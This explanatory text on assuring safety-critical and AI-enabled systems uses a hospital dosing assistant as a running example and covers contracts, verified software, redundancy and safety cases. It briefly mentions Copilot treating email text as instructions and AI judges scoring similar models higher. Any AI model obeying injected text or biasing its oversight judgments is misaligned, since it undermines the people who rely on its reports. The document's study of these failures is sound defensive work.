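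*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts a third case, which Obermeyer and colleagues uncovered in 2019. A US healthcare model selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Black patients had lower costs than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had been concerned about bias but didn't see that using costs as a stand-in for illness would introduce it. Predicting costs more accurately wouldn't have helped, because the harm came from using those predictions to decide who needed extra care.

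### Organisational causes

Cruise also made its position worse after the collision. Fortune (2024) reports that in early communications with some regulators, the company said the car had stopped after hitting the woman, but not that it had then dragged her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision, partly because of this omission, as Cruise acknowledged in a statement. The law firm that reviewed the company's conduct had both Cruise and its parent company, General Motors, as clients. Smith (2024) observes that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover those at General Motors. Outsiders therefore know little about any influence General Motors had.

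Kroll and colleagues trace such accidents to organisations' habits of underestimating risks, rewarding growth more than caution, working in a permanent rush and discouraging bad news. Companies also assume that safe components make a safe system. Boeing, for instance, argued to regulators that a subsystem's record in a military tanker was enough evidence to use it in the 737 MAX. The new version differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about, and fatal crashes followed.

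Another habit is to make a person the last safeguard when they can't realistically do the job. People who mainly watch a machine tend to lose concentration. In 2018 an automated Uber test car failed to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure of the larger system. The hospital's pharmacist could end up in the same position after approving thousands of correct drafts, especially if managers keep raising the number to review each hour.

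Kroll and colleagues studied what preceded well-known disasters. This method can't show how much a rushed schedule raises the chance of an accident, because it leaves out rushed organisations that had no accidents. Their evidence is more useful for understanding how warnings go unheeded. They cite the Challenger space shuttle, whose engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold but could not stop the launch.

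They conclude that permission to object achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to act on the objection. Managers at large technology companies do something similar to keep their websites running. They decide in advance how much disruption is acceptable and delay new features when a service exceeds that limit. They can usually override the rule, but they face some consequences for doing so. The hospital could likewise decide now how many near misses would make it suspend the assistant.

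### Were these ordinary component defects?

A sceptic could say that most of these systems simply had bad parts, and this explanation fits the Cruise collision quite well. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors identified by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired: the vehicle misjudged where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. If the software had got these right, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. Copilot's flaw also depended on a weakness in one component, because the assistant could mistake text in an email for instructions.

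The experiments also offer some support for the view that improving each agent is enough, in which case it may seem unnecessary to discuss combinations. A better model nearly closed the ethics gap in two of the three settings that Shen and colleagues studied, and better instructions fixed the teams in the clinic.

But bad parts can't explain why the same model did worse in a team than alone. In the news task, Opus 4.5 raised the scores of single agents and teams equally, so the gap between them stayed the same. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better when their agents couldn't send messages, although the agents were no more capable than before. In an earlier study, Cemri and colleagues examined seven systems for running teams of agents on more than 200 tasks and found fourteen kinds of failure. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), rewriting prompts wasn't enough to fix these failures,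 which required deeper changes to the teams' structure. The models in the clinic were much newer, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies.

The two explanations are often compatible, because a failure that appears only when components are combined may still be fixable within one component. Each agent in the clinic needed only a few more sentences of instruction. The researchers worked out what to add by watching whole teams fail, and testing one agent with one patient and a half-empty calendar would not have revealed that anything was missing.

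## Designs that allow assurance to carry over to the whole

The teams in the simulated clinic improved once each agent's instructions covered what the rest of the system needed from it. Engineers can write down such needs before connecting the components, using assume-guarantee contracts. A component's contract states the conditions it needs (its assumptions) and what it provides while those conditions hold (its guarantees). Evidence about separate components carries over to the whole if another component's guarantee or a fact about the environment ensures that each assumption holds, and if the guarantees together meet the system's requirement.

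### How contracts work

Let *A* stand for a component's assumptions and *G* for its guarantees. The component satisfies its contract if *G* is true in every run where *A* is true. In the hospital, the record search has *A*₁ and *G*₁, and the dose checker has *A*₂ and *G*₂. Let *E* describe the environment, and let *R* be the requirement that the checker never passes a dose of more than 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram of the patient's real weight. Engineers must then establish three things about the combination.

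1. *E* implies *A*₁, so the search gets what it needs.
2. *E* and *G*₁ together imply *A*₂, so the checker gets what it needs.
3. *E*, *G*₁ and *G*₂ together imply *R*.

If all three hold and each component satisfies its contract, the combination meets *R* in any environment that fits *E*. The hospital could write these contracts for its software.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
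| Record search | Every clinic records the correct unit with each weight | Returns the weight in kilograms, or "unknown" |
| Language model | The request names a drug and gives a weight in kilograms | Returns a drug and a dose in milligrams, in a fixed format |
| Dose checker | The weight is in kilograms | Passes no paracetamol dose above 15 mg per kilogram |
| Ordering interface | The checker marks every draft it passes | Sends only orders with the checker's mark and a pharmacist's signature |

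For the 66-pound child, the search guaranteed only that it would return the number in the weight field. The checker needed kilograms, and nothing guaranteed them, so step 2 would have failed before the assistant handled any patients. The contracts also show that the search's team should make the repair. Once the search guarantees kilograms, the language model's team has no reason to add the second conversion that led to an underdose.

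The language model's contract guarantees only a format, because *R* doesn't depend on the model drafting the right dose. The hospital's reliability requirement does, so the contract would need a figure for the model's accuracy to support that requirement. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that contracts for AI components specify units, how long information is valid, how uncertain it is, and what happens when the component doesn't know. They add that such a contract documents what engineers expect from the component and is not itself a formal guarantee. Engineers still need evidence that the component behaves as expected.

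The last assumption is always about the environment. If a receptionist enters a weight in pounds but labels it kilograms, *E* is false and the argument no longer applies. While the system is in use, the hospital can check for such mistakes by comparing each child's weight with the usual range for that age.

Contracts need more care when two components depend on each other. Suppose the checker keeps its list of approved drafts correct as long as the interface never corrupts it, and the interface never corrupts the list as long as the list is correct. If both fail at the same moment, neither has broken its contract, because the condition each relied on didn't hold. The usual remedy is to require each component to behave correctly at step *n* + 1 if the other has behaved correctly up to step *n*. If both start correctly, they are correct at step 1, therefore at step 2, and so on. This reasoning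 works only for rules that an inspector can check one run at a time, so it doesn't cover secrecy.

### Proof in layers

Contracts can also connect a program to the layers it runs on. In a hierarchical proof, engineers specify each layer of a system by the operations it offers the layer above. They then prove that each layer performs its operations correctly, assuming only that the layer below does the same.

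Suppose the dose checker looks up the limit for paracetamol. At the checker's level, this is a single operation on a table of drugs. One level down, it is a program that reads bytes from a file, and the engineers have to prove that the bytes represent the table and that the program returns the same answer as the table operation. Below that, the disk software has to return the bytes that someone last saved.

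Neumann's PSOS used this method for its layers of hardware and software. If engineers rewrite one layer without changing its specification, they need to redo only that layer's proof. The method also makes clear where proof stops, since the lowest layer rests on assumptions about physical equipment.

### Isolation

Isolation reduces the number of contracts that engineers need. If the language model can't alter the dose checker's memory, engineers can write a proof about the checker without describing how the model works.

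The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls other programs' access to memory. It has about 10,000 lines of C code, and its developers wrote about 480,000 lines of computer-checked proof that this code meets its specification. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took eleven more, and improving the proof tools took another nine. The developers also proved that seL4 can keep programs in separate partitions so that one can't interfere with another, and that the compiled program preserves the meaning of the C code. These proofs assume that the processor works as its manual describes and that a small amount of start-up and machine-level code is correct. They also don't rule out timing leaks, in which one program learns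 a secret from how long another takes.

CHERI, the hardware design that Neumann helped to develop, provides isolation inside a single program. Ordinary programs find data by its address in memory, and a faulty program can calculate the wrong address. CHERI replaces these addresses with protected ones, which also record how much memory the program may use and whether it may read it, change it or run it as code. The processor checks these limits at every use, and a program can only narrow them. The hospital could limit a library that unpacks scanned letters to one letter at a time, so that a bug in the library could damage only that letter. This isolation also depends on whether manufactured chips do exactly what the proved instruction set specifies, which remains an open question.

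Isolation can't stop a wrong message sent by a permitted route. If the search sends 66, the checker will use 66, no matter how well the kernel separates the two programs.

### Attacks on verified vehicles

DARPA tested these ideas against professional attackers in a programme called HACMS. Its researchers worked on several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The attackers had the source code and design documents, and six weeks for each round of attacks.

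Fisher and colleagues report that the attackers initially found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator and fly it themselves. The researchers then rewrote most of its software, about 80,000 lines, with tools that exclude whole classes of bugs. They proved that the new software was memory-safe, that it would reject any message without valid credentials, and that every valid message that reached the quadcopter would eventually affect the motors. With one of the tools, AGREE, they used assume-guarantee contracts to prove properties of the whole design. Over the next six weeks, the attackers could not break in.

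The second phase was a harder test because the researchers deliberately added unverified software, a camera program running on Linux. They put it in one seL4 partition and the security-critical code in another. This time the attackers started inside the Linux partition with full administrator rights. They destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was flying, but couldn't get out of the partition or disturb the flight. They also failed to break into the vehicles from outside. Fisher and colleagues conclude that engineers can make some existing systems safer by rebuilding the foundations and isolating the old software, without replacing all of it.

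The attackers had succeeded against every vehicle before the researchers rebuilt it, so the later failure is informative, though one team's failure doesn't show that nobody could succeed. The programme excluded attacks that need physical access and assumed that the hardware was correct. Jamming could still stop messages from reaching the quadcopter. According to DARPA, parts of government and industry have since adopted the tools.

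### Bugs at the edge of the proof

When people find bugs in verified software, the bugs are usually in something the proof assumed. In 2011, John Regehr reported 325 bugs in C compilers, the programs that translate C into machine instructions. He even found some in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. Fisher and colleagues explain that CompCert's bugs were in a part that its developer hadn't yet verified and in the proof's description of the hardware. Regehr's team found bugs in the middle part of every other compiler, but none in CompCert's, which was verified.

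In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in systems that run on several computers at once. They examined three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, for more than eight months and found 16 bugs.

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disks | 11 |
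| Specifications | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |

The 11 bugs in the connecting code are broken contracts. Verdi's server, for example, relied on one call to the operating system to return a client's whole request. Networks can deliver a request in pieces, and when that happened, the server crashed trying to interpret a fragment. Chapar's servers relied on the network never losing a message, so a single loss could permanently hide an update from some users. Two of the faults in the verification tools were worse in principle, because they could make the tools accept an incorrect program.

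The systems were research prototypes, and Fonseca and colleagues warn against generalising from three systems and 16 bugs. Their result does suggest that testers should concentrate on the code where the bugs occurred, which was only a few hundred lines long in a typical system. A set of testing tools that did this could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

The pattern has continued now that AI writes the proofs. Ten AI agents built and verified lean-zip, a program for compressing files. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it with 105 million automated test runs. The verified code had no memory faults. One test exposed a memory fault in the software that runs every program written in Lean, the language of the proof. Another crashed the unverified part of lean-zip that opens archives.

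### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, few projects had the resources for a proof like seL4's. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

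The libraries already had fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library many random inputs to check whether it crashes. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. Rocq's kernel, a small, separate program, checked each proof. The proofs are about the compiled programs, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. Claude also patched bugs it found along the way. Some of the programs it attempted remain unproved.

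These results are much stronger than any number of random tests, but they cover less than the phrase "verified library" suggests. A library that unpacks scanned letters could satisfy its proof and still return the wrong letter. The hospital might also call the library in a way that the test program never does. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, therefore argues that people should name the verified properties instead of speaking of "formally verified software". Keles also notes that the proofs depend on accurate descriptions of the processor and Linux, which need checking by other means.

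| Proofs | What they establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The kernel meets its specification and can keep partitions apart | Hardware, some start-up and machine-level code, leaks through timing |
| HACMS quadcopter | Memory safety, rejection of messages without credentials, response to valid messages | Hardware, physical attacks, jamming |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | The protocols meet their specifications | Network and disk code, the specifications, the verification tools |
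| 123 libraries | 239 test programs never crash on inputs under 64 megabytes | Whether results are correct, other uses of the libraries, programs with several threads, the descriptions of Linux and the processor |

When proofs take little work to produce, it becomes realistic for the hospital to verify the dose checker and much of the software around it. Such proofs don't help much with the language model, which still has no complete specification.

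### Building reliable systems from unreliable parts

When engineers can't prove a component correct, they can use redundancy, which means running several copies of it and comparing their results. If each of three copies fails once in 1,000 uses, independently of the others, a majority vote goes wrong with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, where *p* is 1/1,000, or about three times in a million. However, copies of the same program will usually make the same mistake on the same input, as Ariane 5's two navigation units did. Redundancy is therefore most useful against random equipment faults. Engineers use diversity to guard against design faults, which means having different teams build different versions.

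A guard checks another component's output and blocks or replaces anything unacceptable. The rate of harm is the component's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures the guard misses. If the component fails once in 1,000 uses and an independent guard misses one failure in 1,000, harm occurs once in a million uses, which is the hospital's figure. If the guard misses 20% of the failures, harm occurs once in 5,000 uses.

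A common-cause failure, in which one fault makes both components fail, can cause most of the harm even when it is rare. Suppose the hospital's language model drafts 1,000 dangerous orders in a million requests, and ten of them result from a wrong patient weight that also misleads the dose checker. The checker misses all ten, along with about one of the other 990. Harm then occurs about 11 times in a million requests instead of once. Even if the checker caught every other mistake, those ten orders would still get through.

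### Do different versions fail independently?

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without consulting one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran each one on a million random test cases.

Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 of the cases, at least two programs failed, roughly ten times as many cases as would be expected if the programs failed independently. Some students had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. Having separate teams write the programs was therefore not enough to justify multiplying their failure rates to estimate how often they would fail together.

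The experiment doesn't show that diversity is useless. No test case made more than eight of the 27 programs fail, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time. Few projects can pay for 27 versions, though, and the size of the effect may differ for other problems and for professional programmers.

Language models also share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Myunghoon Kim and three colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of exam-style questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same basic design had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they had neither in common. In *Great Models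 Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it.

Shared wrong answers are especially harmful to a system that relies on comparison. Suppose the hospital had a second model draft every order and stopped an order only when the two drafts disagreed. If the models gave the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both were wrong, the hospital would notice only 400 of every 1,000 such cases. The rate for medication orders could be higher or lower, since the models in these studies answered exam questions and are older than those in use in late 2026. The hospital would have to measure it with its own models and orders.

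### A guard that may be perfect

Engineers can sometimes multiply probabilities without assuming that two components fail independently. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed how to do this when one component is simple enough that it may have no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby list this method, the "probability of perfection", among the ways to analyse a system's architecture.

Let *p* be the rate of dangerous drafts, and let *q* be the probability that the dose checker has any fault that could let one through.

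1. If the checker has no such fault, it lets no dangerous drafts through.
2. If it has one, then at worst it misses every dangerous draft, and harm occurs at rate *p*.
3. The overall probability of harm per request is therefore at most *p* × *q*.

If one draft in 1,000 is dangerous and the engineers are 99% confident that the checker is perfect, the limit is one in 100,000. The hospital would need 99.9% confidence to reach one in a million. Difficult orders don't invalidate this calculation, as they would with two fallible guards, because whether the checker has a fault doesn't depend on the order. But the calculation does require the engineers' doubts about the checker to be unrelated to their doubts about the figure for *p*.

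"Perfect" must also mean that the checker never fails to prevent the harm. A checker that receives weights in the wrong unit has a relevant fault even if its code is flawless, so the hospital needs the contracts as well as the proof. A second language model can't serve as the checker, because nobody could justify 99% confidence that it never misses a dangerous draft.

### Trusting AI components as little as possible

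This difference between simple programs and trained models is central to Bloomfield and Rushby's dependability perspective. They argue that suitable guards and backups can give engineers strong assurance for the whole system while assuming very little about the AI.

Engineers developed this method before modern AI so that they could use commercial software in critical equipment such as cars, even though they often couldn't inspect its inner workings. They keep the parts that prevent harm small, separate them from everything else, and concentrate their efforts there. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar arrangement called Simplex. A learned controller normally runs the machine while a monitor checks for violations, and a simple, verified controller takes over if the monitor detects one. In the hospital, the paper-like form that doctors fill in when the language model is down could serve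 as the simple controller.

Such a guard needs reliable information as well as a definite rule to enforce. A self-driving car's guard could use ordinary physics to calculate whether the car can stop in time for a cyclist 20 metres ahead, but the system has to detect the cyclist first. Usually only AI can recognise a cyclist from camera images, so the guard depends on the same kind of technology it is supposed to check. The hospital's checker avoids this difficulty as long as weights and allergies are entries in a database. If an allergy appears only in a scanned letter, an AI program has to read it, and the program's mistakes can cause errors in both the checker and the language model.

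Bloomfield and Rushby look for ways to reduce the trust that a guard places in AI perception, though they don't claim to have removed this problem. Their suggestions include using different kinds of sensors or models, and explanations that other software can check. They also suggest dividing the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, into much smaller "micro-ODDs". Engineers might then have good evidence that a car detects cyclists on dry roads in daylight, and make it slow down in other conditions. A guard can also have its own guard. The first might use AI to recognise obstacles, while a simpler one behind it stops the car when a radar detects anything solid at close range. Bloomfield and Rushby want the series to end in conventional components that engineers can fully assure, although the simplest guards will recognise fewer dangers.

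### Assuring the model itself

One argument for assuring the model instead is that a guard enforces only the rules somebody thought of, while a more trustworthy model might also avoid harms that no rule covers. An ambitious programme for assuring the model is "Guaranteed Safe AI", whose supporters hope to prove that an AI system's behaviour will stay within a safety specification. Bloomfield and Rushby considered it speculative in 2025. AI has since made proofs much easier to produce, but such a guarantee would also need an accurate mathematical description of the world in which the AI acts and of everything that counts as harm.

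Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, propose using a more trustworthy model to supervise a less trustworthy one. In their example, Scientist AI, a model called the Predictor, which has no goals of its own, estimates the probable consequences of actions proposed by a separate program. Before an important action, the system compares the Predictor's estimates with limits people set, then allows the action, asks for human approval or switches to a safer alternative.

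Two features of the training are meant to make the Predictor honest. The developers reward it for estimating what the evidence supports, and never for the effects its predictions have on the world, so it should have no incentive to manipulate anyone. They also label statements with their sources. If a company claims that its drug is safe, the Predictor learns that the company made this claim, and must assess separately whether the drug is safe.

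In the hospital, a Predictor might flag 66 kg as an unlikely weight for a nine-year-old, even if nobody had written a rule about it. This would fill a gap in the dose checker's protection. But the Predictor is also a trained model, and Lu and Bengio describe its design without giving an error rate. Even with no incentive to deceive, it can make mistakes, and these could be the same ones that the language model makes. Lu and Bengio call the Predictor complementary to controls outside the model, and their design includes conventional software checks, independent verification and limits on what the AI can access.

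How much a better model improves the whole system depends on which mistakes it stops making. Suppose the hospital's supplier reduces dangerous drafts from 1,000 in a million to 100, but the ten caused by wrong patient weights remain. The checker was already catching nearly all of the 900 that the supplier eliminated, so dangerous orders reaching the ward fall only from about 11 in a million to about ten. Correcting the patient weights without changing the model would reduce them to about one.

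## What an assurance case is and how well it works

The hospital now has contracts for its components, a proof about its dose checker and an estimate of how often patients' weights are wrong. Before the hospital switches the assistant on, someone has to explain why these make the system safe enough. An assurance case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety.

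### From rules to arguments

*Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Regulators of other industries mostly told companies which precautions to take and then checked that they had taken them. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report by Graydon and Holloway (2016), describes two faults that a British committee on safety and health at work found in this approach in the 1970s. Companies followed the rules without thinking, and so missed chances to reduce risks. Rules also took so long to make that they were often out of date before they took effect or soon afterwards. Britain therefore began to require operators to assess their own risks, choose suitable precautions and justify their choices.

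In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that complying with detailed regulations had not been enough to ensure safety. Britain then made safety cases compulsory for offshore installations. Zotov (2021) notes in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* that such requirements existed before Piper Alpha, but that the disaster did much to spread them to other hazardous industries. Railways, armed forces, car makers and some medical device manufacturers now use safety cases.

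### Claim, context, argument and evidence

The claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the dose checker never passes a dose above its limit". Its context includes the version of the system, the conditions of use and the definitions of any unclear words. Evidence can be test results, proofs, audits or records of past use. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim, usually by dividing the claim into subclaims that are easier to support.

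The main novelty of an assurance case is its explicit argument. NASA's *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases* points out that older standards essentially specified only the evidence a manufacturer had to produce. Such a standard might require 10,000 tests of a dose checker without explaining why 10,000 are enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that the claim must be about outcomes, so showing that the developer followed good practice isn't enough. Readers should also assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

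Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York developed the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), and the consultancy Adelard developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). Both groups drew on the work of Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who studied how people argue outside formal logic.

| Part of the case | In CAE | In GSN |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A claim, in an ellipse | A goal, in a rectangle |
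| Context | Usually in the wording of the claim | A context box with rounded ends |
| Argument | An argument, in a rounded box | A strategy, in a parallelogram |
| Evidence | Evidence, in a rectangle | A solution, in a circle |

In both notations, lines connect each claim to whatever supports it, so a reader can start at the top claim and follow the lines down to a test report or a proof.

### A small case for the hospital

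The hospital's top claim is that no more than one order in a million reaches a patient above the safe maximum dose. The context is the current software, this hospital's wards and the pharmacy's table of maximum doses. The claim covers only overdoses, so the hospital's full safety requirement would need similar claims about wrong drugs and missed allergies. The evidence below is invented.

| Subject | Subclaim | Evidence |
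|---|---|---|
| Components | The dose checker passes no dose above the table's maximum for the weight it receives | A proof about the checker's code |
| Interfaces | The checker receives the recorded weight in kilograms, and only orders it has passed can leave the system | Contracts, and inspection and tests of the connecting code |
| Environment | At most 20 orders in a million use a recorded weight wrong enough to hide an overdose | An audit of 150,000 past orders that found no such weight |
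| Human review | The pharmacist misses at most one overdose in 20 | A trial in which pharmacists caught all 60 planted overdoses |

The argument has four steps.

1. If the subclaims about components and interfaces are true, an overdose can get past the checker only when the recorded weight is wrong.
2. That happens in at most 20 orders in a million.
3. The pharmacist misses at most one in 20 of those orders.
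4. Therefore, at most one order in a million reaches a patient above the safe maximum dose.

This argument doesn't rely on the language model, but it does rely on all four subclaims. If the hospital is 99% confident in each of the first two and 95% confident in each of the other two, its confidence in the top claim may be as low as 88%.

The subclaim about the checker also needs more than a proof of its code. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three checks, which they take from proposals for certifying aircraft software. "Intent" means that the specification achieves what people need, "correctness" means that the program meets the specification, and "innocuity" means that anything else in the program does no harm. The proof covers correctness. The checker would fail on intent if its specification left out the daily total. It could fail on innocuity if the developers installed a whole library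 to get one function, and another function in that library could alter the table of doses.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or an inference. The hospital's case has a serious one. In the trial, the planted overdoses were too large for the weight on the screen, so pharmacists could catch them by comparing the dose with the weight. But the overdoses that get past the checker are those in which the recorded weight is wrong. The dose then matches the weight on the screen, so the pharmacist has no reason to object.

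The trial results are accurate, but the trial tested a different kind of mistake. If pharmacists miss every overdose that a wrong weight hides, as many as 20 orders in a million could reach patients with doses above the safe maximum. Step 3 fails, and the top claim loses its support. The hospital could repair the argument by displaying the patient's age and the usual weight range for that age, then repeating the trial with wrong weights.

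### What testing can support

The hospital might prefer to skip this argument and test the whole assistant. If no overdose occurs in *n* trials, the hospital can calculate how high the true overdose rate could still be.

1. Let *p* be the true rate. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no overdose is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
2. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. At any higher rate, a clean record would be even less likely.
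3. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time at 500 orders a day |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 in 20 | 3 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 6 days |
| 150,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 300 days |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 16 years |

The hospital therefore needs about three million trials without an overdose to support the top claim. If one overdose occurs, the hospital needs about 4.7 million trials in total.

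A computer could send three million invented requests through the software much faster than the wards could. But the pharmacist is also part of the system, and three million reviews at one minute each would take 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that testers must also draw the trials at random from the real pattern of use, reproduce the real surroundings and judge every result correctly. If whoever invents the requests doesn't think to include weights in pounds, three million successes will be no evidence that the system handles them correctly. The conditions must also stay the same, so the hospital may have to repeat the trials when the supplier replaces the language model.

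The assurance case needs far fewer trials because it divides the problem. The audit covers 150,000 orders and the trial only 60, and their two bounds multiply to one in a million. The proof and the inspection rule out other ways for an overdose to get through. But the smaller number of trials is enough only if the argument is sound. The defeater invalidated the multiplication, and more trials with the same planted overdoses would not have made it valid again.

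Assessing the risk of very rare failures therefore requires evidence about how a system works as well as how it has performed. Bloomfield and Rushby expect testing and past use to provide much of the evidence when the possible harm is modest. When the possible harm is greater, analysis of the design becomes more important, and tests mainly check the assumptions behind that analysis.

Engineers can also extend a claim gradually, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. In their example, a new product needs to run for 100,000 hours in its first year without a serious failure. If the engineers were already 95% confident that it had no faults, 10,000 hours of successful testing would be enough. A first year without a serious failure would then support a prediction for the second, when more copies are in service. Early users face a higher estimated risk than later ones, but Bloomfield and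 Rushby consider this acceptable if the risk is low enough from the start. Since the method requires initial confidence in the design, the hospital could use it for the dose checker but not for the language model.

### Looking for reasons to doubt

The hospital found its defeater because someone asked how the trial had worked. Bloomfield and Rushby's method, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), makes such questions a regular part of writing a case. It restricts arguments to five kinds of step, each with conditions that the writers must justify.

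- Decomposition divides a claim into parts, which must together cover the whole.
- Substitution replaces one claim with an equivalent one. For example, a proof about the tested checker applies to the installed checker only if they are identical.
- Concretion makes a vague term exact, as when the hospital defines "safe maximum dose" by the pharmacy's table.
- Calculation derives one figure from others, as when the hospital multiplies 20 in a million by one in 20.
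- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to a test, a proof or an observation.

As far as possible, the subclaims should logically imply the claim above them, not merely make it more plausible. This makes gaps easier to find, because a critic can ask how the top claim could be false if all the subclaims were true.

Assurance 2.0 also has a demanding standard for when to stop looking for objections. Rushby (2017) gives the example of Alice, who believes a clock without considering that it might be faulty. Even if the clock happens to be right, her belief is not well justified. A belief is "indefeasible" if people have considered every possibility so thoroughly that no new evidence would change their minds. Nobody can be sure of that, so in practice they ask whether they can imagine any such evidence. The test therefore depends on what people can imagine, and a team that has never encountered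 a clinic that uses pounds could pass it honestly and still be wrong.

To reduce this danger, reviewers write counterclaims or even whole counter-cases arguing that the system is unsafe. Some of their objections are rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false. For example, three overdoses reaching patients in the last 200,000 orders would rebut the top claim. Others are undercutting defeaters, which remove the support for a claim without showing that it is false. The objection to the pharmacists' trial is undercutting, because pharmacists might be good at noticing wrong weights even though nobody has tested this.

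The finished case includes the defeaters and the replies to them. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar and Hunter (2025) note that people usually search for defeaters without any structure. They sort defeaters from real cases into seven broad categories, which reviewers could use as a checklist.

Some doubts remain after the search. A receptionist might enter another child's weight, and checking it against the usual range wouldn't expose the mistake if that weight is normal for the patient's age. The hospital can change the system, for example by weighing children again on the ward, or accept the problem as a residual doubt. If nobody can remove or reduce a serious doubt, the case has failed. But Bloomfield and Rushby don't give a threshold for "serious", as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out, so practitioners have to set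 their own. Bloomfield and Rushby also don't offer a single score for a case. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which applies the method, no single measurement can express confidence in a case.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Leveson, who developed STPA, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is safe, and a regulator who reads the argument may start to think the same way. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible,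 to produce a safety case free of this bias.

The usual example of a failed safety case is that of the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The design had allowed this for decades, but the contractors and officials who had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod missed the danger.

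Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who later became a judge, led the official review. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he recalls that the ministry had outsourced the work to the aircraft's original manufacturers. None of the people who flew or maintained Nimrods at their base took part, and very few knew the case existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with. The case also didn't address the lack of a fire-suppression system in the part of the aircraft where the fire broke out.

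The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from the review reproduced in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A good record sets an upper bound on the failure rate only while conditions stay the same, but the Nimrods were getting older, and modifications for in-flight refuelling had added to the risk of fire.

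Haddon-Cave's findings fit Leveson's criticism closely, but he recommended keeping safety cases. In the extract in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he judges that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" to focus attention on managing risks instead of assuming safety. They would be short, and the services would write them themselves, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the aircraft. According to Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (2009), the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. In 2017 he still called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly.

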